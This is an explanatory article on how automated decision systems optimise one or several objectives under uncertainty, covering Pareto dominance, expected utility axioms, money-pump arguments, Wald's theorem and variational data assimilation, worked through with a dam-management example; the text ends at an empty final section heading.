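# Single-objective and multi-objective decision-making in automated systems under uncertainty

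## What does it mean for an automated system to optimise one objective?

Automated decision systems choose among options by calculation. Route planners choose roads this way, warehouse software chooses delivery schedules, and reservoir controllers choose settings for gates and valves. Most such systems compute a score for every option and take the option with the highest score, or the lowest if the score measures cost or error. Engineers call this optimisation, and the rule that produces the score an objective function. A smaller group of methods keeps several scores separate, or works with several competing descriptions of the world at once. Decision theorists, operations researchers and computer scientists disagree about when one score and one description are enough.

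### The parts of a decision

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker can take the umbrella or leave it at home, and philosophers call these options acts. A state of the world is something outside the walker's control that affects how the choice turns out, in this case rain or no rain. An outcome is the result of an act in a given state. Here, the walker ends up wet, dry but carrying an umbrella, or dry with free hands.

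A table can list the options in rows and the states in columns, with exactly one outcome in each cell. This requires that the states do not overlap, that together they cover every possibility, and that no state rules out an option. The last condition is easy to get wrong in practice. For a dam operator, "the town floods" is a poor choice of state because it depends partly on how the operator runs the dam. "Heavy rain falls upstream" is a proper state because the operator has no control over it.

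To act on such a table, a machine also needs an objective function and a description of what is uncertain. The objective function assigns each outcome a number, which decision theorists call its utility. In the umbrella case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 10 to being dry with free hands, 5 to being dry with an umbrella and 0 to being wet. The description of what is uncertain may be a definite forecast ("it will rain") or a probability for each state, such as 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain.

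Each option *a* earns a number *u*(*a*, *s*) in state *s*. If the forecast gives a single state, the system computes *u*(*a*, *s*) for every option in that state and chooses the option with the largest number. If the forecast gives probabilities for several states instead, each option has one number per state, and the system must reduce these to a single number. It usually does this by averaging them with the probabilities as weights, which yields the option's expected utility. Both procedures are single-objective choice because they compare options by one number each. This is convenient because the system can compare any two options, since one number is higher or they are equal.

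### A dam with three policies

For example, an automated controller might manage a dam above a town. The reservoir stores the town's water and its empty space catches floodwater, so storing more water leaves less room for the next storm. The controller chooses among three policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. It can keep the reservoir full, low or half full. Each policy has two invented scores, and higher is better.

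| Policy | Water supply, *or* a dry year | Flood safety, *or* a wet year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep full | 90 | 20 |
| Keep low | 20 | 90 |
| Keep half full | 50 | 50 |

We can first read the columns as two objectives in the same year. "Keep full" then earns 90 for water supply and 20 for flood safety, and the town lives with both results. A method is multi-objective if it keeps these two scores separate while it searches for good options. Someone may still combine the scores at the end, or look at the pairs and pick one.

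Without a merged score, the basic way to compare options is by dominance. Option *a* dominates option *b* if *a* scores at least as high as *b* on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. An option that no other option dominates is called Pareto-optimal, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Any option that beats it on one objective is worse on another. The scores of all Pareto-optimal options form the Pareto front.

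All three dam policies are Pareto-optimal because none dominates another. "Keep full" scores 90 on water supply and 20 on flood safety, "keep low" scores 20 on supply and 90 on safety, and "keep half full" scores 50 on both. In every pair, the policy with the higher supply score has the lower safety score.

Dominance rules out wasteful policies but doesn't identify the sensible ones among those that remain, and it removes none of the three policies in the table. If a fourth policy scored 45 on water supply and 45 on flood safety, "keep half full" would dominate it, and the operator could drop it without deciding how much supply matters compared with flood safety. But a fifth policy that scored 91 on supply and 0 on flood safety would be Pareto-optimal, because no other policy reaches 91 on supply, even though few towns would want it.

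The same columns could instead show one objective, such as how well the valley fares overall, in two possible years. A full reservoir carries the valley through a dry year (90) but leaves it exposed in a wet one (20). The numbers are the same, so the three comparisons come out as before, and again no policy is at least as good as another in both years and better in one. But the town gets both of the outcomes listed for a policy when the columns are objectives and only one when they are years, and the operator must choose the policy before knowing which one.

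Treating a score of 90 for water supply as worth the same as a 90 for flood safety requires a value judgement, because the two scores measure different things, whereas a 90 in a dry year and a 90 in a wet year are amounts of the same thing. Dominance works in both cases because it compares options one column at a time. Any rule that combines the numbers in a row also needs weights for importance if the columns are objectives, or probabilities if they are years.

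### The claim that nearly all systems work this way

In *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?* (2019), Parson, Lempert and colleagues claimed that virtually every automated decision system, whether learning-based or conventional, optimises a single-valued function. They wrote that this is clearest when preferences are known and nothing is uncertain, but that systems built for uncertainty do much the same. Such a system may maximise an expected payoff under stated probabilities or sample uncertain inputs from a specified range. It may also use data assimilation, which combines a model's forecast with new observations to estimate the current state of, for example, the atmosphere. They argued that all these systems optimise the function "relative to a single characterization, deterministic or stochastic, of conditions in the world".

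A single model can be stochastic, with a lot of random variation inside it. A probability distribution over a thousand rainfall patterns counts as one characterisation because it assigns each pattern a single probability. A dam controller that simulates ten thousand random years therefore still uses one description of the world, provided that all the years are drawn from the same distribution.

Parson and colleagues give little evidence for the claim in the paper itself. They cite no survey of systems, and they describe their wider proposals as the output of "just two days of discussions". Lempert also has a position to defend, because he works on the alternatives. He was still making the case for plural models and robust solutions in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025). These limits don't make the claim false, but it is best read as an informed generalisation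 to check against particular kinds of system.

The claim that a system optimises one objective also needs a restriction, or it becomes true by definition. If a system ends up with one option, even by tossing a coin, we can define a function that assigns 1 to that option and 0 to all the others, and the system has "maximised" that function. The claim has content only if it concerns functions that the system actually uses, such as ones that its designers wrote down or that guide its training or search.

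Hard limits are a less clear case. Suppose the dam controller must never let the water rise above a certain mark, and it maximises water supply among the policies that respect this limit. It still ranks the permitted policies by one number, so it fits the claim as worded. But some of what the town cares about is now represented by the limit instead of that number. A designer can keep a second goal out of the objective function in this way without adopting a multi-objective method, but the controller then treats every water level below the mark as equally safe.

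The claim combines a single specification of what is valuable with a single description of the world, and a designer can give up either one without the other. Suppose everybody at the dam accepts the same rainfall forecast, but the town council wants water supply and flood safety scored separately. The controller then has two objectives and one description. If the council instead agrees on a single measure, such as the total cost of shortages and flood damage, but two hydrologists defend different probabilities for a wet year, the controller has one objective and two descriptions. Listing a dry year and a wet year as separate columns does not by itself create two descriptions, because the controller would still have only one if the hydrologists agreed on the probabilities.

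Philosophers divide expected utility theory in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to the theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists three components: a utility function, a probability function, and a rule that combines them into one value for each option. Critics can dispute any one of these while accepting the others.

Critics of using a single utility function point to goods that are hard to compare. Someone may have no preference between a career in the military and a career as a priest, and may still have none after the army offers slightly higher pay. If the two careers had been exactly equal in value, the extra pay would have decided the choice. One way to model such a person is with a set of utility functions, each of which ranks the careers in its own way. Critics of using a single probability function point to cases where there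 is little evidence. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, the evidence doesn't seem to support any particular probability that the next item is toothpaste. Some theorists therefore represent the state of belief by a set of distributions, called a credal set.

The third component, the combining rule, complicates Parson and colleagues' account, because a system can hold a set of distributions and still finish with one number per option. For example, it might compute an option's expected utility under every distribution in the set and keep the lowest. This system maximises a single-valued function even though it doesn't rely on a single description of the world, so we can't tell from a final score how many descriptions went into it.

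### When nobody can supply the inputs

Everything so far assumes that somebody can fill in the table and the probabilities. Often nobody can, or several people can but their answers conflict. Policy analysts call this deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the models that relate the driving forces in a system, the probability distributions for its key variables, and the value of the alternative outcomes.

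Other definitions of deep uncertainty differ slightly. The DMDU Society, a professional association for decision making under deep uncertainty, includes doubt about which consequences to consider. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* includes doubt about where the system ends. For a dam, the analyst has to decide whether farms forty kilometres downstream belong in the model. All these definitions build on the distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, to which one can attach a probability, and uncertainty, to which one cannot.

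The modern definition of deep uncertainty is broader than Knight's in two ways. It covers values as well as facts, so a dispute over how to rank flood safety against water supply counts as deep uncertainty even if the rainfall forecast is perfect. It also covers disagreement, not just ignorance, so an operator who must act on the advice of two hydrologists is deeply uncertain if each is sure of a different probability distribution.

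Under these conditions the table may need more columns. If the dam operator cares about water supply and flood safety, and the year could be dry or wet, the table needs four columns, one for each objective in each kind of year. *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework for adaptive robust decision-making* (2023) formalises this arrangement. It writes *f*<sub>*ip*</sub> for objective *i* in scenario (possible future) *p*, and calls an option Pareto-optimal if no other option improves one objective in one scenario without making some objective worse in some scenario. This definition doesn't use probabilities. Robust decision making (RDM), which looks for policies that do acceptably well across many possible futures, also relaxes both features of the standard design, and Parson and colleagues conjectured that it could have powerful implications in AI.

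Even a method that keeps objectives separate may reduce them to a single number at the last step. *Decision support for sustainable forest harvest planning using multi-scenario multiobjective robust optimization* (2024) applies the many-column table to forestry. The method first finds the best possible value of every objective in every scenario. The decision-maker then sets a target for each column, and a function converts these targets into a single-objective problem that a standard solver can handle. The solver has a single objective, but it is built from targets a person set separately, so whether the method counts as optimising one objective depends on which stage one considers.

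As the analyst adds objectives or scenarios, dominance alone tends to rule out fewer options. An option that was dominated on two of them can become Pareto-optimal by doing well on a third, while an option that was already Pareto-optimal stays so, ties aside.

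## How does expected utility reduce a choice to one number?

Dominance rules out none of the dam operator's three policies. Expected utility ranks them using the same table, by multiplying each score by the probability of that kind of year and adding the results. Suppose the operator gives a dry year a probability of 0.6 and a wet year 0.4, and treats the scores as utilities. "Keep full" then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62, and "keep low" has 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 90 = 48. "Keep half full" has 50, because it scores 50 in either year. The operator keeps the reservoir full because that policy has the highest expected utility.

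The expected utility of option *a* is the sum of *P*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) over all states *s*, where *P*(*s*) is the probability of state *s* and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the outcome of *a* in that state. This average is meaningful only if the utility scale does more than rank outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two gambles. One has equal chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and the other has equal chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers record only the order of the outcomes, we can relabel the 5 as a 10, which raises the second gamble's average to 5 and makes it look better.

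The distances between the numbers must therefore carry information. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get that information from a person's preferences between gambles.

### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered an agent, human or otherwise, that compares lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with only one outcome. They assumed that the agent's preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms.

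Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, so the agent can't have no view. This seems demanding in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where a person must rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think a rational person needn't be able to do this, because rationality constrains the judgements people make but doesn't oblige them to make one about everything. Most decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps in their preferences without breaking the other axioms.

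Transitivity requires that if *B* is at least as good as *A*, and *C* at least as good as *B*, then *C* is at least as good as *A*. Someone choosing among three cars might violate this by preferring *B* to *A* for speed, *C* to *B* for safety and *A* to *C* for looks. The philosopher John Broome objects that the value of a fully described car shouldn't depend on which car it is compared with.

Continuity requires that if *B* is better than *A* and worse than *C*, some lottery between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*. No outcome can then be so bad that even the smallest chance of it is unacceptable. Many people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, accepting a tiny risk of death, even though they say they would never risk their lives for $10. An operator violates continuity if no amount of water would persuade them to accept even the slightest increase in the chance of a dam failure.

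Independence concerns lotteries that share a component. If the agent likes *B* at least as much as *A*, then it must also like "*B* with probability *p*, otherwise *C*" at least as much as "*A* with probability *p*, otherwise *C*". The shared chance of *C* must not affect the comparison. Of the four axioms, this is the one that people most famously break. The economist Maurice Allais devised the standard case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

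| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because its payoff is certain, and L3 to L4 because both are risky and L3 has the larger prize. No utility function fits both choices. If we cancel the last column, preferring L2 to L1 implies that 0.34 × *u*($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × *u*($2,500) + 0.01 × *u*($0), and preferring L3 to L4 implies the reverse.

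One defence of independence is to redescribe the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 comes with regret, so it is a different outcome from winning nothing in L3, and the choices no longer conflict with the axiom. But if theorists may redescribe outcomes whenever a choice doesn't fit, the axiom no longer rules anything out. Other theorists, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak, change the theory instead. Buchak replaces the axiom with a weaker one and adds a function for how readily a person trades chances of good results for risks of bad ones. Her theory still ranks options by one number, but not by an average weighted only by probability.

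### From preferences to a utility scale

An agent that satisfies all four axioms in effect has a utility function, which we can find by asking a few questions about lotteries. We give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery with a chance *p* of the best outcome and 1 − *p* of the worst. The outcome's utility is *p*. For example, suppose someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 0.75 chance of Cardiff and a 0.25 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

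By independence, we can replace each outcome in a lottery with a lottery between the best and worst outcomes that the agent likes equally well, without changing how much the agent values the whole. Only the best and worst outcomes are now possible. The overall chance of the best one is the sum of each original outcome's probability times its utility, which is the expected utility of the original lottery. Since the agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, it must rank all lotteries by expected utility, assuming it doesn't care whether chance operates in one stage or two.

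The converse of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also holds. If an agent's preferences maximise expected utility, they satisfy the axioms. The utility scale is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. The method therefore gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's. Two people might both give Bangkok a utility of 0.75, even though one finds the whole range of destinations thrilling and the other finds it dull.

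The theorem starts with preferences and uses numbers to describe them, but engineers usually write down the numbers first and let the machine's preferences follow. *One-Off Decisions*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, does this for a delivery robot that might slip and fall down some stairs. The robot can take a short route or a longer, safer one, and it can wear heavy pads that make a fall less damaging. The designer gives the best outcome 100 and the worst 0, and scores the others by asking about lotteries. If the robot wears pads on the short route, a fall might score 35 and a safe arrival 95. If the chance of a fall were 0.2, this plan would have an expected utility of 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83, which the robot could compare with the expected utilities of its other three plans.

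By treating the raw scores as utilities in the dam calculation, the operator implicitly answered one of these questions, accepting that a certain 50 is as good as a 43 per cent chance of 90 and otherwise 20. With these utilities, "keep half full" can never be the best choice. If the probability of a dry year is *p*, "keep full" has an expected utility of 20 + 70*p* and "keep low" has 90 − 70*p*, and the larger of these is at least 55 for every *p*.

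Suppose instead that utility equals the square root of the score. Raising the score from 20 to 50 then adds 2.60 to utility, while raising it from 50 to 90 adds only 2.42, so avoiding a bad year matters more than improving a fair one. If the two kinds of year are equally likely, "keep full" and "keep low" each have an expected utility of (9.49 + 4.47) / 2 = 6.98. "Keep half full" has an expected utility of 7.07, so an expected-utility maximiser chooses it. The maximiser can therefore hedge without a second objective.

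The square root makes the operator only slightly cautious, so "keep half full" wins only if the probability of a dry year is between about 0.48 and 0.52. At 0.6, a full reservoir wins again, with an expected utility of 7.48 against 7.07. If utility is instead the logarithm of the score, which penalises low scores more heavily, "keep half full" wins even at 0.6. Critics such as Buchak object that this approach merges a person's attitude to risk with how much they value extra water, since someone may value every extra unit equally and still dislike risk.

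### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treated these probabilities as objective chances, like those of a fair die. A dam operator has rainfall records, but someone still has to judge whether they apply to next year. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived both utilities and probabilities from preferences.

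Savage's agent compares acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. We can find out which states the agent thinks are more likely by offering it bets. Suppose the operator must choose between a bet that wins a prize if next year is dry and a bet that wins the same prize if next year is wet. If the operator cares only about the prize and picks the bet on a dry year, the operator must think a dry year is more likely.

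Coin tosses can turn this comparison into a number. Four tosses of a fair coin have 16 equally likely sequences. If the operator would rather bet on a dry year than on getting one of nine chosen sequences, but would rather bet on getting one of ten than on a dry year, then the operator's probability for a dry year is between 9/16 and 10/16. Using more tosses narrows the range.

Savage's proof uses six axioms about preferences. Preferences must be complete and transitive. When two acts have the same outcome in some states, the agent must ignore those states in comparing them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle, and it plays the role of independence. The ranking of outcomes must not depend on which state occurs, and the size of a prize must not change which event the agent prefers to bet on. The agent must also prefer some outcome to another, and it must be possible to divide the states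 finely enough, for example by the results of repeated coin tosses. Savage proved that an agent meeting these conditions maximises expected utility with exactly one probability function. On this view, relying on one distribution follows from having consistent preferences, though the choices that Daniel Ellsberg described between bets with known and unknown odds challenge it.

Savage's theory requires each outcome to have the same value in every state. A full reservoir is worth more in a drought than in a flood, so the operator can't list "a full reservoir" as an outcome and must list "a full reservoir in a dry year". But Savage's proof also requires the operator to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that delivers "a full reservoir in a dry year" when the year is wet. Nobody could perform that act, and it's unclear what preferring it would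 mean. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a theory in 1965 that avoids such acts, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferences in his theory no longer determine a unique probability function. The same preferences can fit two functions equally well, even if one makes the first of two events more likely and the other makes the second more likely.

### Several attributes in one utility function

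The delivery robot's scale already covers speed, weight and damage. Its designer could judge each outcome as a whole because there were only eight. Six attributes with ten levels each would make a million combinations, so the designer would need a formula that combines a separate utility for each attribute into an overall utility. This method is called multi-attribute utility, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions for such formulas in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

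We can apply it to the dam by reading the columns as water supply and flood safety in the same year. Let *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> be the town's utilities for supply and safety, each running from 0 to 1. The simplest formula is a weighted sum:

*u* = *k*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>, with *k*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub> = 1.

An additive utility function is correct only under additive independence, which means that the town cares about the chances for each attribute separately and not about how the attributes are paired. An analyst can check this by offering the council two gambles. The first gives a 50 per cent chance that supply and safety are both at their best and a 50 per cent chance that both are at their worst. The second gives a 50 per cent chance of the best supply with the worst safety and a 50 per cent chance of the worst supply with the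 best safety. Each attribute has the same chances in both gambles, so under additive independence the council must be indifferent between them.

The council might well have a preference. If either a flood or a water shortage is enough to ruin the year, the mixed results are nearly as bad as losing both. The council would then choose the all-or-nothing gamble, because only that gamble offers a chance of a good year. A weighted sum cannot represent this preference, whatever the weights.

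A weaker condition, mutual utility independence, may still hold. It requires that the council's preferences among gambles on supply stay the same whatever the fixed level of safety, and the same with the attributes exchanged. The analyst might ask whether the council prefers a supply score of 50 for certain to equal chances of 90 and 20, first with the town well protected and then with it exposed. If such answers don't change, the formula gains one term:

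*u* = *k*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *k*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>2</sub>)*u*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>.

Analysts call this form multiplicative because, after rescaling, it becomes a product of one factor per attribute. It reduces to the weighted sum when *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> add to 1. With three or more attributes, the independence condition must hold between every group of attributes and the rest.

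The constant *k*<sub>1</sub> is the utility of the best supply combined with the worst safety, and *k*<sub>2</sub> is the utility of the worst supply combined with the best safety. Suppose the council sets both constants to 0.2, and its utility for each attribute is the score divided by 100. "Keep full" then gets 0.18 + 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.328, as does "keep low". "Keep half full" gets the highest value, 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35. With an equally weighted sum, it would have fallen short, with 0.50 against 0.55.

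If the answers about supply change with the level of safety, neither formula applies, and the analyst has to redefine the attributes or ask about combinations directly. All these checks concern the council's preferences, so data about the river cannot replace them. They also assume that the council can answer, which critics doubt for values that have no common measure. Designers often skip these checks. *One-Off Decisions* observes that the utility in aircraft maintenance decisions is often the company's profit, with accidents entered as costs, rather than safety, as one might hope.

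### Why a rational agent might need such a function

The theorems show what follows from the axioms, but not why an agent should obey them. The best-known reason is that an agent that breaks the axioms can lose money through its own choices. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts, as a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. The academic prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the prestige outweighs the small loss of pay, but prefers assistant to full because the difference in pay is large. A dean repeatedly offers to swap the current contract for one the academic prefers, charging $20 each time. After three swaps the academic has the original contract and is $60 poorer.

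An academic who knows the dean's plan can look ahead and avoid paying to end up back with the original contract. At the last swap, the academic would pay to return to the full professorship, so accepting the swap before it would lead to the original contract minus some money. The academic therefore refuses that earlier swap and stays an assistant professor, having paid only for an improvement.

Gustafsson therefore describes a different pump that works on people who look ahead. The academic holds the full professorship, and the dean makes up to three offers, each only if the academic has refused the ones before:

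1. Pay a small fee, keep the full professorship and receive no more offers.
2. Swap it for the associate professorship.
3. Swap it for the assistant professorship.

The academic would accept the third offer because they prefer the assistant professorship to the full one. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant professorships, and the academic would choose the associate one. The first offer is then a choice between the full professorship minus a fee and the associate professorship. The academic prefers the full professorship even after the fee, so they pay for a position they could have had for free by refusing every offer.

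Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter that few people will ever meet such a dean, because whether someone's preferences are rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. A more serious objection is that the academic could decide to refuse all three offers and stick to that decision. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online discussion post, makes this objection using someone with circular preferences among pizza toppings. The plan works, but at the third offer the academic has to turn down a contract they prefer to the one they hold, so they are no longer acting on their circular preferences.

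A similar argument supports using probabilities. Suppose the operator would pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the year is dry and $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is wet. An operator who buys both pays $110 and is certain to get back $100. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and an agent is vulnerable to one exactly when its degrees of belief break the rules of probability.

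### Wald's theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald arrived at expected utility in the 1940s without asking about preferences between gambles. He studied decision rules, which specify an action for every possible observation, such as a policy for the dam for each seasonal forecast. He compared rules by dominance, using each rule's average result in each state. Wald showed that, under certain conditions, every undominated rule maximises expected utility for some prior, a probability distribution over the states before any observation.

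We can plot each of the dam operator's policies as a point, with its result in a dry year on one axis and its result in a wet year on the other. The operator may also choose between policies at random, which adds the points on the straight lines between them. Together the points form a shape with no dents, and the undominated choices lie on its upper-right edge. Through each point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that has the whole shape on one side. The slope of the line gives the probabilities of dry and wet years for which that choice is best.

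On the raw scores, "keep half full" is not the best choice for any probability, even though none of the other policies dominates it. It is not a counterexample, because tossing a coin between "keep full" and "keep low" gives an average of 55 in both dry and wet years, which dominates 50 in each. On the square-root scale, the coin toss averages only 6.98 in each kind of year, so "keep half full", with 7.07, is undominated. It is then the best choice when the two kinds of year are equally likely.

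When there are finitely many states, observations and actions, a rule is undominated if and only if it is optimal for some prior that gives every state positive probability. In infinite problems, some undominated rules are not optimal for any prior, but the theorem shows that, under further conditions, they are limits of rules that are each optimal for some prior.

Wald's result strongly supports acting as if one had a single distribution, because any rule that no distribution could justify can be improved on. But it doesn't identify which distribution to use, so an operator with a prior of 0.1 for a dry year passes the test as easily as one with 0.9. Elliott Thornley (2023) adds in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences over results. If the council can't rank water supply against flood safety, there is no single number to plot on each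 axis.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

Completeness therefore needs its own defence, and the natural one is another money pump. Suppose the council compares policies by dominance alone, treating the columns as objectives. It plans to keep the reservoir full, which scores 90 on supply and 20 on safety. Someone offers a switch to "keep low", which scores 20 and 90. The council ranks neither policy above the other, so it may accept. It is then offered a worse version of "keep full" that scores 89 and 20. It doesn't rank this above or below "keep low" either, so it may accept again and end up with 89 and 20 when it could have kept 90 and 20.

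The council's preferences allowed this loss but didn't force it, since the council could have refused either switch. Gustafsson constructs a version that does force it, given a principle of caution: don't pass up an option if doing so might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything you prefer. The council again starts with "keep full" and gets up to four offers, each only if it has refused the earlier ones:

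1. Pay a small fee to keep "keep full" and end the offers.
2. Pay a larger fee for the same thing.
3. Switch to "keep low" for free.
4. Switch to "keep low" for a fee.

The council might accept or refuse the fourth offer. A cautious council therefore accepts the third, because refusing might lead to the same switch with a fee added. At the second offer, it chooses between "keep full" minus the larger fee and "keep low", and it might again choose either. So a cautious council accepts the first offer and pays the small fee, although refusing all four would have cost nothing.

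Thornley replies that the council can protect itself with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the two-step pump, a council that gave up 90 and 20 won't accept 89 and 20. The policy also works against the four offers. The council won't pay for the switch to "keep low" at the fourth offer after refusing it for free, and it won't pay the larger fee after refusing the small one. Refusing the first offer can no longer lead to anything worse, so the council has no reason to accept it out of caution.

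Unlike the plan to refuse the dean's offers, this policy never requires the council to act against a preference. Suppose the council turned down *A* and now faces *B* and *C*, and *B* is worse than *A*. The policy excludes *B*, but this would go against the council's preferences only if it preferred *B* to *C*. In that case *C* would be worse than *A* too, and a council that looked ahead would not have given up *A* for two worse options. Thornley's argument assumes that the council's strict preferences are transitive and that it knows in advance what offers it will get. Without that knowledge, it might find that every remaining option is worse than something it has refused, and then it couldn't follow the policy.

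The policy also makes the council's choices depend on its past. A council that has given up "keep full" must refuse the 89-and-20 version, but a newly elected council with the same preferences and the same two options may take it. Someone has to keep a record of the refused options and pass it on. Gustafsson considers this a mistake in reasoning, because the lost option is a sunk cost and only the remaining options should guide a choice. Thornley thinks the agent has good reason to remember, since doing so protects it from every pump of this kind without making it give up anything it prefers. An automated system can usually store a list of refused options easily, so the threat of exploitation alone gives its designer little reason to insist on complete preferences.

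The dispute over completeness also matters for the other axioms. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity and independence assume completeness, and in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* he argues that the one for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump, even when he assumes completeness.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can still use expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common approach that represents the agent by a set of pairs, each made up of a probability function and a utility function that together fill the gaps in one way. Each option then has one expected utility per pair. The agent compares options by dominance across these values, which may leave more than one option undominated.

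## How does data assimilation fit the same pattern?

A dam operator who averages over dry and wet years needs probabilities for them, which depend partly on present conditions such as upstream snow and soil moisture. Nobody can measure all of these conditions directly, so weather services and hydrologists estimate them by data assimilation. Parson and colleagues counted data assimilation among the methods that optimise one function relative to one description of the world. That classification is accurate for the methods most weather services use, except that these methods optimise an estimate of the state, and someone else chooses the action.

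### Forecast, observe, correct

Weather models describe the atmosphere by values such as temperature, wind and humidity at points on a grid. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of these values at about a billion and the number of observations at about ten million, so the observations alone can't determine all these values. The model fills the gaps by carrying information from well-observed areas to places with few instruments, such as the southern oceans.

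Each cycle starts with a forecast, which meteorologists call the background, made from the previous estimate. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations then provide measurements. Many of these don't correspond directly to anything in the model. A satellite measures radiation, for example, so the system needs a formula, called the observation operator, for the radiation that a given state of the atmosphere would produce. The system compares the predicted measurements with the real ones and corrects the forecast. The corrected state, called the analysis, is the starting point for the next forecast. Weather services typically repeat the cycle every six hours.

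The forecast supplies a prior probability distribution over states, and Bayes' rule updates it with the observations. Carrassi and colleagues warn that the choice of prior is subjective and can strongly affect the results, sometimes for the worse. A full distribution over a billion variables is also far too large to compute, so most methods assume that all errors are Gaussian, or follow a bell curve. A mean and a set of variances and covariances then describe the whole distribution.

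### The cost function

*Variational* methods make the correction by minimising a single number. *Variational Data-Consistent Assimilation* (2025) defines them as methods that minimise a scalar objective function measuring the mismatch between model outputs and observations. For one temperature *x*, with a forecast *f* and an observation *y*, the function is

*J*(*x*) = (*x* − *f*)² / 2*B* + (*x* − *y*)² / 2*R*.

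*B* is the variance of the forecast error, meaning its average squared size, and *R* is the variance of the observation error. The first term grows as *x* moves away from the forecast, and the second grows as *x* moves away from the observation. Dividing by the variances penalizes a departure from the more accurate source more heavily.

Suppose the forecast is 20 °C with an error variance of 4, and a thermometer reads 23 °C with an error variance of 1. The objective function is 4.5 at the forecast, because the forecast is three degrees from an accurate reading, and 1.125 at the reading itself. Its minimum is 0.9, at 22.4 °C.

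This minimum is also the most probable temperature. With Gaussian errors, the forecast gives each value of *x* a probability density proportional to exp(−(*x* − *f*)² / 2*B*). The chance of the thermometer reading *y* if the temperature is *x* is proportional to exp(−(*x* − *y*)² / 2*R*). If the two errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives a probability density for *x* proportional to the product of these expressions, exp(−*J*(*x*)), which is largest where *J* is smallest. The result is another bell curve, with a variance of 0.8, so the estimate is more accurate than either source.

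With many variables, *x* and *y* become lists of numbers, *B* and *R* become matrices and the observation operator *H* converts states into predicted measurements:

*J*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *f*)<sup>T</sup>*B*<sup>−1</sup>(*x* − *f*) + ½(*y* − *H*(*x*))<sup>T</sup>*R*<sup>−1</sup>(*y* − *H*(*x*)).

The matrix *B* describes how forecast errors at different places are correlated. If the forecast tends to be too cold in two neighbouring valleys at once, a thermometer reading in one valley corrects the forecast temperature in both.

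The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed variances. Suppose a forecaster assumes the forecast variance is 1 when it is actually 4. The forecast and the thermometer then get equal weight, the estimate is 21.5 °C and the calculated variance is 0.5. The true variance is 0.5² × 4 + 0.5² × 1 = 1.25, which is higher than the thermometer's variance of 1. The forecaster's 95 per cent confidence interval would contain the true temperature only about 78 per cent of the time.

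The forecaster can partly check for this mistake by comparing forecasts with readings over many days. The differences should have a variance of *B* + *R*, which is 5 here, while the forecaster's assumptions imply 2. But this check can't determine how much of the 5 comes from each source. A forecast variance of 1 and a thermometer variance of 4 would also add up to 5, but would give an estimate of 20.6 °C.

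### The Kalman filter, 4D-Var and ensembles

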